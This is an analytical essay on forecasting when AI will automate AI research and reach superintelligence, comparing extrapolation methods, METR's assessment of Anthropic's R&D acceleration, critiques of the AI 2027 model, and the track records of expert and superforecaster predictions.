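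The easiest way to find where two forecasters disagree about ASI is to split each forecast into the date when AI automates AI research and the time from then until ASI. Suppose one forecaster expects automated research in 2028 and ASI seven years later, while another expects automated research in 2034 and ASI one year later. Both forecast ASI in 2035, but if AI automated AI research in 2028, the first would still expect ASI in 2035 and the second would move to 2029.

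### Three trends that might lead to an automated coder

Forecasters usually start with the automated coder, because coding is the part of AI research with the best data. They choose something that grows fairly steadily, measure it today, decide what level it will have reached when an automated coder exists, and count the doublings in between:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required level / present level).

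An error in either level changes the number of doublings, but an error in the doubling time stretches or shrinks the whole wait.

The first version of the project's model used time horizons. Their main advantage is that METR measures them, but it is unclear how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo wondered in December whether one month at an 80 percent success rate would be enough, or whether it would take 100 years. Those answers differ by a factor of 1,200, or a little over ten doublings. At the four-month doubling time he adopted in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, requiring the longer horizon delays the forecast date by almost three and a half years. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

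Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve. If AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of any length, its horizon (the length of task it can complete) must become infinite at some point, which steady doubling can't achieve. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks also probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Both points suggest that doublings get quicker. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, while steady doubling would produce only ten in that time. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with a steady one and kept his other inputs the same, his forecast for an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the steady curve gave 2030.

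The choice of tasks used to measure horizons also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times longer on work that is easy to check and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 corresponds to 17 months of growth and a factor of three to about six.

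Revenue is a cruder measure, but it doesn't require anyone to design a test. In late 2025 the leading AI company had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. It would get there in autumn 2033 if revenue tripled every year, or about September 2029 if it grew tenfold. Every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off, so the date depends heavily on whether AI is an exception.

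In August 2026 the AI Futures Project linked revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points, and the index was climbing about 15 points a year, which implied roughly tenfold revenue growth a year. The forecasters assumed growth of only five to seven times a year, because they expected Anthropic's tenfold growth to slow. They also had to guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. At sixfold annual growth, a guess that is ten times too high makes the forecast date about 15 months too late.

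### The uplift method, one input at a time

The project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that doubles is (uplift − 1). In August, Kokotajlo's inputs were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

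The table shows what happens to that date when someone changes the inputs.

| Change | Doublings | Months | Automated coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.25 | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
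| Required uplift of 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 and doubling time of 8 months | 6.6 | 53 | Start of 2031 |

All of these alternatives have a source except the eight-month doubling time, which is invented. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of programmers, but thought this was too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey in April. The project's full model gives a median of 32 for the required uplift.

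The required level, which causes much difficulty with time horizons, has little effect here. Raising it from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. The other two inputs matter much more. Lowering the present uplift to 1.2 adds about a year, as does using the slower doubling time, but making both changes adds more than two and a half years.

Surveys are better evidence of how fast AI uplift is growing than of its present level. If Anthropic's staff always report three times the true value of (uplift − 1), the estimated doubling time is still correct, but the starting point is 1.6 doublings too high, which makes the forecast eight months too early. The growth estimate is reliable only if the exaggeration stays constant, and the two surveys behind it weren't very similar. The first reported a median uplift of 1.25 among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second reported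 a geometric mean of 4.

The simple formula also assumes that the doubling time never changes. In the project's full model, it shortens near the end as AI takes over the last tasks that programmers do better. Slower growth in computing power or staff can lengthen it. The "epistemics and alignment" bottleneck that Halstead suggested would also slow progress. If AI's reliability and honesty improve more slowly than its technical skill, people will have to keep checking its code, and uplift may stop following its earlier trend.

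### From automated coding to automated research

Even with an automated coder, humans still have to decide which experiments are worth running. The newest evidence on when AI will take over that job too is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. They found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the ECI.

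If AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimated, the AI-driven speed-up is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old pace. Lifland and colleagues used that figure in their November update. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning the new pace into a date for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

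| Method | Date for the SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

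The last method gives the earliest date and is the easiest to question. When an event happens that a model gave less than a 4 percent chance, either the event was a rare one or the model may be wrong. Filtering the runs assumes that the model's structure is sound and only its inputs were wrong. Lifland and his colleagues saw this problem and looked for faults in the structure too, but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

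A forecaster can accept all of METR's data and still infer a much smaller speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase to a 1.4-fold pace, its contribution is about 1.3. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving itself) that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A forecaster who shared that expectation has little reason to change their dates if they trust the 1.4 estimate, but may have to move them by years if they trust the 1.9.

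Forecasts also depend on the choice of baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. METR treated staff estimates of their own productivity as very weak evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those estimates had reached about 12-fold in October, double the figure a few months earlier. Anyone who entered 12 as the coding uplift in the August formula would get an automated coder in February 2027, four months after the October estimates.

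Some forecasters also have evidence that others lack. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, also called for much more concrete evidence. Outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's reading of data they can't check. Zvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

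### What lengthens or shortens the gap

Once AI masters coding, the time left until superintelligence depends first on its research taste, meaning how well it already chooses experiments. If it chooses them almost as well as the best researchers, that time is short, but if it writes perfect code for badly chosen experiments, humans will direct the research for longer.

Experiments also need computing power, which better programmers can't supply. Suppose a project spends half its time writing code and half waiting for results. Making the coding 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.9 times faster. To speed the project up by 1.7 times, AI would have to speed up coding nearly sixfold. A company that progresses 1.7 times as fast is therefore much more significant than programmers who are 1.7 times as productive. For the same reason, better coding matters less and less after the automated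 coder, while better research taste gets more out of the same computing power.

Against this, ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project looks at successive doublings of the speed-up that AI gives to research, after AI has automated all of it, and asks how long each takes compared with the one before. Call that ratio *b*. If *b* is below 1, progress feeds on itself and the doublings come faster and faster. If it is above 1, they keep slowing down. When the first doubling takes *T* months, *n* of them take

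*T* × (1 − *b*ⁿ) / (1 − *b*).

Suppose ASI is ten doublings away, the first doubling takes two months, and each later one takes *b* times as long as the one before. If *b* is 0.7, roughly the median in the old *AI 2027* model, all ten take six and a half months. If *b* is 1, they take 20 months. If *b* is 1.2, the median in the December 2025 model, they take more than four years. Nobody has measured *b*, and largely the same people produced both medians in the same year.

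These ratios count only improvements in taste. Computing power keeps growing in the newer model, so ASI can arrive fairly quickly even when *b* is above 1. The ratio was below 1 in 38 percent of the model's runs, and in 17 percent it was at least as favourable to fast progress as the old median.

The forecasters estimate *b* from three things: how much better the best researchers choose experiments than the median researcher, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how fast ideas get harder to find. By August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo were close on the first, with ratios between 4 and about 4.4. They differed more on how quickly taste improves, with Lifland entering 2.3 on the model's scale, Halstead 2.69 and Kokotajlo 3. Lifland had just raised his figure from 2.1 after seeing a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. A good test of taste could therefore narrow the disagreement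 between these forecasters more than another coding benchmark would.

But the August version allowed for the time it takes to retrain a model before anyone benefits from a better algorithm, which makes very short gaps less likely. Improving chips and building more chip factories takes longer than rewriting software, so hardware can do little to shorten a gap of a few months but a lot to shorten one that would otherwise last ten years.

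Halstead allowed for both effects by hand. In each run he capped the time from automated coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal chances. That halves the model's probability of a gap longer than five years. He also gave each run a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum gap, in case research has slow steps that nobody has thought of. These are judgement calls, but a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the results change.

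### Lifland's gap and Alexander's gaps

In December 2025, with Lifland's inputs, the model gave ASI a 26 percent chance of following the automated coder within a year and a 43 percent chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because of hardware, which affected the three-year figure much more. He also thought that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to research that needs less computing power.

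On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander starts from a different milestone and gives separate gaps for two kinds of superintelligence.

| Forecast | From | To | Chances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland | Automated coder | ASI, AI Futures Project | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| Alexander, "superhuman gap" | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 4, 75% under 10 |
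| Alexander, "Bostromian superintelligence gap" | The same | AI that could advance technology by a century in a year | 25% under 2 years, 50% under 10, 75% under 50 |

Alexander and Lifland disagree more about the speed of progress than it appears from the similar figures in the first two rows. Alexander's gap probably starts later than Lifland's, because an AI that can do nine tenths of knowledge work can presumably program. If the two men agreed about speed, Alexander's gap would therefore be shorter, but it is somewhat longer.

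Alexander argues that the superhuman gap could be short because AI went from childlike to expert in many fields within a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, AI went from beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. He also argues that the gap could be longer, because training data above the human level is scarce and AI's skills are uneven. An AI might beat an expert because it is brilliant at part of the task, but still be too foolish at another part to do what a genius does.

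His second gap is longer because technology advances when many people tinker with what already exists. If each new level takes more than a year to spread, a century of progress can't fit into one year, however clever the AI. He partly answers this himself by pointing out that people discovered more in a single recent year than in the century after 4100 BC, so a large speed-up must be possible. This shows that progress can accelerate, but the earlier acceleration took thousands of years and billions more people, so it is little evidence of whether one year would be enough.

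### Converting a coding date into a date for superintelligence

A reader who has one forecast for the automated coder and another for the gap between it and ASI can combine them to estimate the chance of ASI by a deadline. For each year, the reader multiplies the chance that the automated coder arrives then by the chance that the gap is short enough for ASI to arrive before the deadline, and then adds up the results. The table uses invented arrival chances and Lifland's forecast for the gap, with the automated coder arriving in the middle of each year. I interpolated linearly between his two figures and added a little for the half-year beyond three years.

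| Automated coder arrives in | Chance | Time left to end of 2030 | Chance the gap is short enough | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 15% | 3.5 years | 63% | 9.5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 2.5 years | 52.5% | 6.3% |
| 2029 | 10% | 1.5 years | 37.5% | 3.8% |
| 2030 | 8% | 0.5 years | 15% | 1.2% |
| Total | 45% | | | About 21% |

So a 45 percent chance of an automated coder by the end of 2030 becomes about a 21 percent chance of ASI. Almost half of that 21 percent comes from the coder arriving in 2027, which leaves the most time for the second step. Moving every arrival chance one year later, so that 2027 has none, lowers the total to 14 percent.

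Changing the gap has a comparable effect. With the same arrival chances, Alexander's superhuman gap gives about 15 percent and his Bostromian gap about 10 percent. These are not his forecasts, because his gaps start from a different milestone. Two forecasters who say 21 percent and 10 percent may therefore agree completely about when AI will automate coding.

The two steps are probably linked, although the calculation treats them as independent. Both the automated coder and ASI would come sooner if AI learns new skills easily, and later if experiments need more computing power than expected. In the December model, doublings were at least as fast as the old *AI 2027* median in 17 percent of all runs, but in 35 percent of the runs where a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Part of that link comes from inputs that affect both steps, and part from correlations that the modellers added deliberately.

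An example with two equally likely worlds shows the effect on the total. In the fast world, the chances of an automated coder arriving in each of the four years are 25, 18, 13 and 9 percent. In the slow world they are 5, 6, 7 and 7 percent, so the averages match the table. Every chance in the gap column is 40 percent higher than the table's value in the fast world and 40 percent lower in the slow world, which also leaves the averages unchanged. The chance of ASI by the end of 2030 is then 44 percent in the fast world and 6 percent in the slow one. The average is 25 percent, four points more than before.

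Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival and fast progress go together. If the automated coder comes late, companies will by then have built enormous computing power. The first methods to succeed may also use it wastefully, which would leave plenty of room for quick improvement. Swapping the gaps between the two imaginary worlds lowers the total to about 16 percent. So two people who agree on every figure in the table can still differ by nine percentage points just because they disagree about how the steps are connected.

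Some forecasts assume, without saying so, that if automated coding takes longer to arrive, the step from there to superintelligence will take longer too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) point out that if reality moves at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this second step, which the scenario completes in a year, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Applying the same pace to both steps makes their lengths perfectly correlated. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delay, before counting any help from AI.

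### Does the model add anything to its authors' intuition?

Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, a pseudonymous critic called titotal argued that its timelines model had very little empirical support and that its choice of accelerating curve was arbitrary. He also objected to the forecasters' habit of adjusting a fitted curve by judgement. With enough adjustable inputs, almost any date can look like the result of a calculation. One reader concluded that the model was no better than a graph drawn by hand.

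Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for the mistakes he had found. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical results, and that two of its parts were inconsistent. But they defended using judgement, because no data exist for some of the most important factors. Leaving such a factor out means assuming it has no effect, which is also a guess. They added that someone who rejected the accelerating curve but accepted the rest would still get more than a 10 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

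Their principle seems right, but titotal was right about how much depended on the guesses. Three sets of forecasters used the model and got medians of 2027, 2028 and 2032. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that they had not yet looked closely at one part of the critique, on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. When they rebuilt the model, the date moved by five years, and that issue accounted for two of them. Part of the fault was a bug, but they had also assumed that doubling research effort permanently doubles the rate of progress, which ignores ideas getting harder to find.

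A defender of the scenario suggested reading the model as a check that the scenario did not contradict known trends. Such a model can serve that purpose. It can also show which inputs drive the date, as the uplift table does, but where those inputs are intuitive guesses, putting them in a model doesn't make them measurements.

### Is the feedback loop weak?

Naam offers evidence that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew more slowly than benchmarks predicted, which suggests another reason for later dates. If AI improves quickly on tests but slowly at real research, it won't do much to speed up the next round of improvement. METR's finding doesn't rule this out, because it mostly covers well-defined tasks with easily checked answers.

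Redwood Research also finds that horizons are shorter on companies' internal tasks, by a factor of two or three, but says the difference doesn't seem to be growing rapidly. Naam's figures imply that it grew from June to October. At a four-month doubling time, a constant factor of three delays the automated coder by about six months. If the difference is growing, the true doubling time is longer, and in the uplift model, going from five months to eight pushes the forecast back by more than a year. Repeated measurements of the same kinds of internal work would do more to show whether the difference is growing than another benchmark record would.

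Even a real speed-up need not become an explosion. The AI Futures Project partly agrees, because in 62 percent of its runs better research taste alone would not make the doublings get faster. But it expects more than many sceptics do from growing computing power and further automation, which is why its model still gave a 43 percent chance of reaching ASI within three years of an automated coder.

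METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about this several times during the assessment and have little confidence in it. Their conclusion is mild evidence against a weak loop in 2027 and hardly any evidence about 2030.

### Is an ingredient missing?

All the extrapolations assume that more of the same kind of progress leads to an automated coder and then to ASI. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi doubts this because he thinks a strong mind needs a large number of algorithmic ideas. He argues that evolution found them through a long, rich search, and that people have discovered only a few. He thinks AI's success at a growing list of tasks is weak evidence that it has the rest, because it learns from far more data than a child does and handles unfamiliar problems badly. He asks what justifies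 concluding that AI will soon be able to do new tasks from the fact that it can do more and more of them.

Tsvi's opponent in this written debate began by saying that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level. Tsvi gave the good answer that AI learns mostly from what humans write, so one would expect it to slow down there. His opponent conceded the point, but said that companies have already raised that limit twice. Training on people's ratings of answers lets a model aim for the best that people can recognise, not just what they usually write. Training on problems with automatically checkable answers removes the need for a human judge as well. The opponent also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers reached about the level of GPT-2, an early language model, with roughly as much text as a person learns from.

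Another participant compared this to whack-a-mole. Each time someone names a weakness, an optimist proposes a fix, but there will always be weaknesses that nobody has named. The reply was that researchers who fail to make AI more capable can try again, and that if AI can do enough of the research, it can help find whatever is missing even before it has overcome every weakness.

That reply is strong if the missing pieces are many and small, but weaker if one large idea is missing, because AI that lacks the idea may be poor at finding it. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken Tsvi's case on novelty, at least where a computer can check the answer. They weaken his point about data much less, since a model can prove a new theorem and still need far more examples than a person to learn an unfamiliar job.

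Kokotajlo has found most claims about the limits of present methods unimpressive, but he considers learning on the job and learning from little data the two most plausible obstacles. In December he thought AI might have come only a small fraction of the way to human level in either. But he doubted that AI needs these abilities to automate AI research, because a company could pool what all the deployed copies of its model learn, retrain the model often and give it huge files of notes.

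A forecaster can include this doubt in the conversion. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an essential idea is missing, and that if one is, ASI has only a 5 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If the earlier 21 percent assumed that nothing was missing, the total falls to about 16 percent. The effect on the median can be much larger, because nobody can extrapolate when a missing idea will be found. Tsvi's opponent says his own median for superintelligence is years away after he has been talking to Kokotajlo and decades away after he has been talking to Tsvi.

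## How well the forecasters have done so far

Nobody can score a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, because it hasn't arrived yet, but we can check other parts of a forecaster's record. The most direct evidence is accuracy on nearer questions, such as next year's benchmark results or company revenues. Forecasters should also be well calibrated, meaning that about a quarter of the things they call 25 percent likely happen. It also helps to know how a forecaster's dates have changed over the years, and whether they changed because of news about AI or for some other reason.

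AI experts were not guaranteed to forecast well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, cites a long study in which political experts predicted worse than crude extrapolation. It suggests that forecasts of AI could be better, because progress in fields such as genomics and solar energy has been fairly regular. It also notes that its respondents expected many smaller milestones within ten years, so checking those predictions would show how reliable the respondents were.

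### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it contains many numerical predictions. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. They gave each quantity a pace of 1 if it was moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it was moving half as fast. They averaged these by category and got between 58 and 66 percent, which they summarised as roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

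A plain average of the 15 predictions would have made the forecasters look better, with a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They rejected it because seven of the predictions concern computing power, and they are much less sure about what a given amount of computing power will achieve than about how much there will be.

The results varied a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the scenario predicted that AI would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the authors had shared, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the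 second figure, because readers saw that graph.

The lowest score, 17 percent, was for how much AI speeds up software research. One of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this mostly reflected a correction to the starting estimate. The forecasters had thought AI was already speeding researchers up noticeably in early 2025, but METR then ran a randomised trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without. By the end of 2025 the forecasters' estimate had only climbed back to their original figure for early 2025, so the score makes progress look slower than it was.

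In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the increase may come from a change in which predictions were graded. The update dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on pace. The largest error was the prediction that public concern about AI would grow, which it had not done in the survey the authors had picked. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

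By November the weakest score had become the strongest. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This figure covers overall AI progress at one company, so it doesn't strictly contradict the earlier result. But one new measurement changed the assessment of the part of the scenario that matters most for superintelligence.

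This assessment is limited because the authors graded their own work. They chose which predictions to count, how to average them and which curve to compare with METR's data. They also judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, although they admit that some were already true when published. Still, there is little sign that they favored themselves in February, when they chose the averaging method that gave the lower pace. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, gave a more favorable result. It put reality only about a month behind the scenario six months after publication, or at roughly 80 percent of the scenario's pace.

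### How two forecasters' dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median AGI forecasts, and it now uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI. Some of the early entries are reconstructions, and the last row for each man is calculated from the change reported in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Stated in | Median | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Kokotajlo** | | |
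| 2018 | 2070 | None; inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | None; inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None; the forecast was for a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None; he was by then at OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
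| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in coding agents than expected |
| **Lifland** | | |
| 2021 | 2060 | Suspicion that people in AI safety lean towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
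| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results of the team's model; a strong score on a research benchmark |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model gave dates even earlier than his |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; METR's trial with programmers |
| November 2025 | 2035 | First results of the rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | The same as Kokotajlo's |

The biggest change in Kokotajlo's forecast, from 2050 to 2030 within a year, is hard to interpret because the milestone changed too. Humanity could pass a point of no return before any AI matches the top experts at everything.

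A forecaster who expects next year's news to bring their date forward should bring it forward now, so a good forecaster's date should move both earlier and later over time. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in 16, so this is mild evidence that he was reacting too slowly to news. The pattern seems to have been common, since all five expert groups reviewed in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* had shortened their estimates in recent years. Since 2025 both men have moved their dates later and then earlier again, which looks more like good forecasting.

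The reasons forecasters give for revising their timelines are more informative than the dates. Lifland's median became four years later between April and November 2025, and most of the reasons he gives are repairs to his own team's model. The repairs may have been right, but they show that he had been relying on a faulty calculation. He also admits that the people around him influenced his view in mid-2024. This is useful to know because such influence can reflect real evidence but can just as easily be a source of bias, and few forecasters admit to it.

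In January 2026 several newspapers presented this history as one dramatic retreat. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the AI Futures Project had been confident of 2027. The Washington Post and other papers compared the scenario's old most likely year with a new median, and one of the medians the Post used came from a tweet by Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project accepts that the mistake was easy to make, because it had not published its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

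Comparing the mode from one year with the median from the next can show a delay when nobody has changed their mind. In the illustrative table for the automated coder, the median is three years later than the mode, so a journalist who took the mode one year and the median the next would report a three-year delay. Kokotajlo's median really had moved later, but by April he had reversed more than half of the change.

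### Superforecasters and AI specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can be used to compare kinds of forecaster. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI scores, and the table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

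| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because some other technologies advanced more slowly than forecast, and the experts were further off on those. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters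 and 0.60 million from experts.

So the experts' lead on AI may not show special insight. People who work on a technology may expect it to advance quickly, which would have made the AI specialists' forecasts look good and the climate specialists' forecasts look bad. There were also few AI specialists. According to Hadshar, only five answered the tournament's question about whether AGI would exist by 2030.

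Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The choice of questions favored these rules somewhat, because many concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers made the forecasts much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend.

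Later panels also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected AI to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that the set held only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant five. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though no single model had solved more than one. The forecast was too low, but with so few problems it is hard to say by how much.

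The panel's next test was clearer. In spring 2026, when AI could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half at an 80 percent success rate, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long those tasks would be by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. In the same survey, both groups reacted as people should to having been too slow. They raised their summer 2025 estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040, and superforecasters, who had started lower, moved about twice as far as experts.

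Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded his own forecasts for the same panel. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. AI had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He says one of his mistakes was failing to see that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

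The worst miss he reports came from the December 2024 survey of published AI researchers, whose median estimate for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and social media.

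| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

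These forecasters were roughly right about benchmarks but worse at predicting AI's real-world effects. They underestimated AI revenue by nearly half, even though half of them expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI thinks their real-world predictions were worse partly because there is less good data on those effects to extrapolate.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

Company leaders have mostly made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Redwood Research judged later that year that the prediction hadn't come true, though it found the question somewhat complicated. Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that things they promised in six months generally took six to 18 months.

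Anthropic's larger claim was that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It is unclear how strong this claim was, because the company's blog post said "we expect" while the document it sent to the White House said only "could emerge". The Redwood post assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50 percent and put its own estimate at 6 percent. It proposed to call the claim false if AI clearly couldn't automate AI research, or most remote white-collar work, by the start of July 2027.

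The post also described what would have to happen in 2026 for Anthropic to be right. AI would have to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June and five times as fast by September, and fully automate their work by December. Redwood itself expected that in December AI would make them 1.75 times as fast and could usually finish tasks of nearly a day.

Events have landed somewhere in between. In August Kokotajlo guessed that AI was doubling programmers' speed, which is short of the June checkpoint, while Anthropic's staff had already claimed fourfold in April. METR's assessment in October is harder to square with Redwood's picture. The post had argued that making engineers *ten* times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70 percent. A 70 percent speed-up is what METR's central estimate implied for Anthropic. Either the engineers had sped up far more than Redwood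 expected, or AI progress responds more strongly to their help. (The lower estimates that some analysts draw from METR's data would soften this conclusion.)

Redwood's forecasts for other indicators were also too slow. It read METR's trend as implying that AI would complete three-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, AI reached that level in April. It expected AI companies' annualised revenue to be about $100 billion by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that amount by July 2026.

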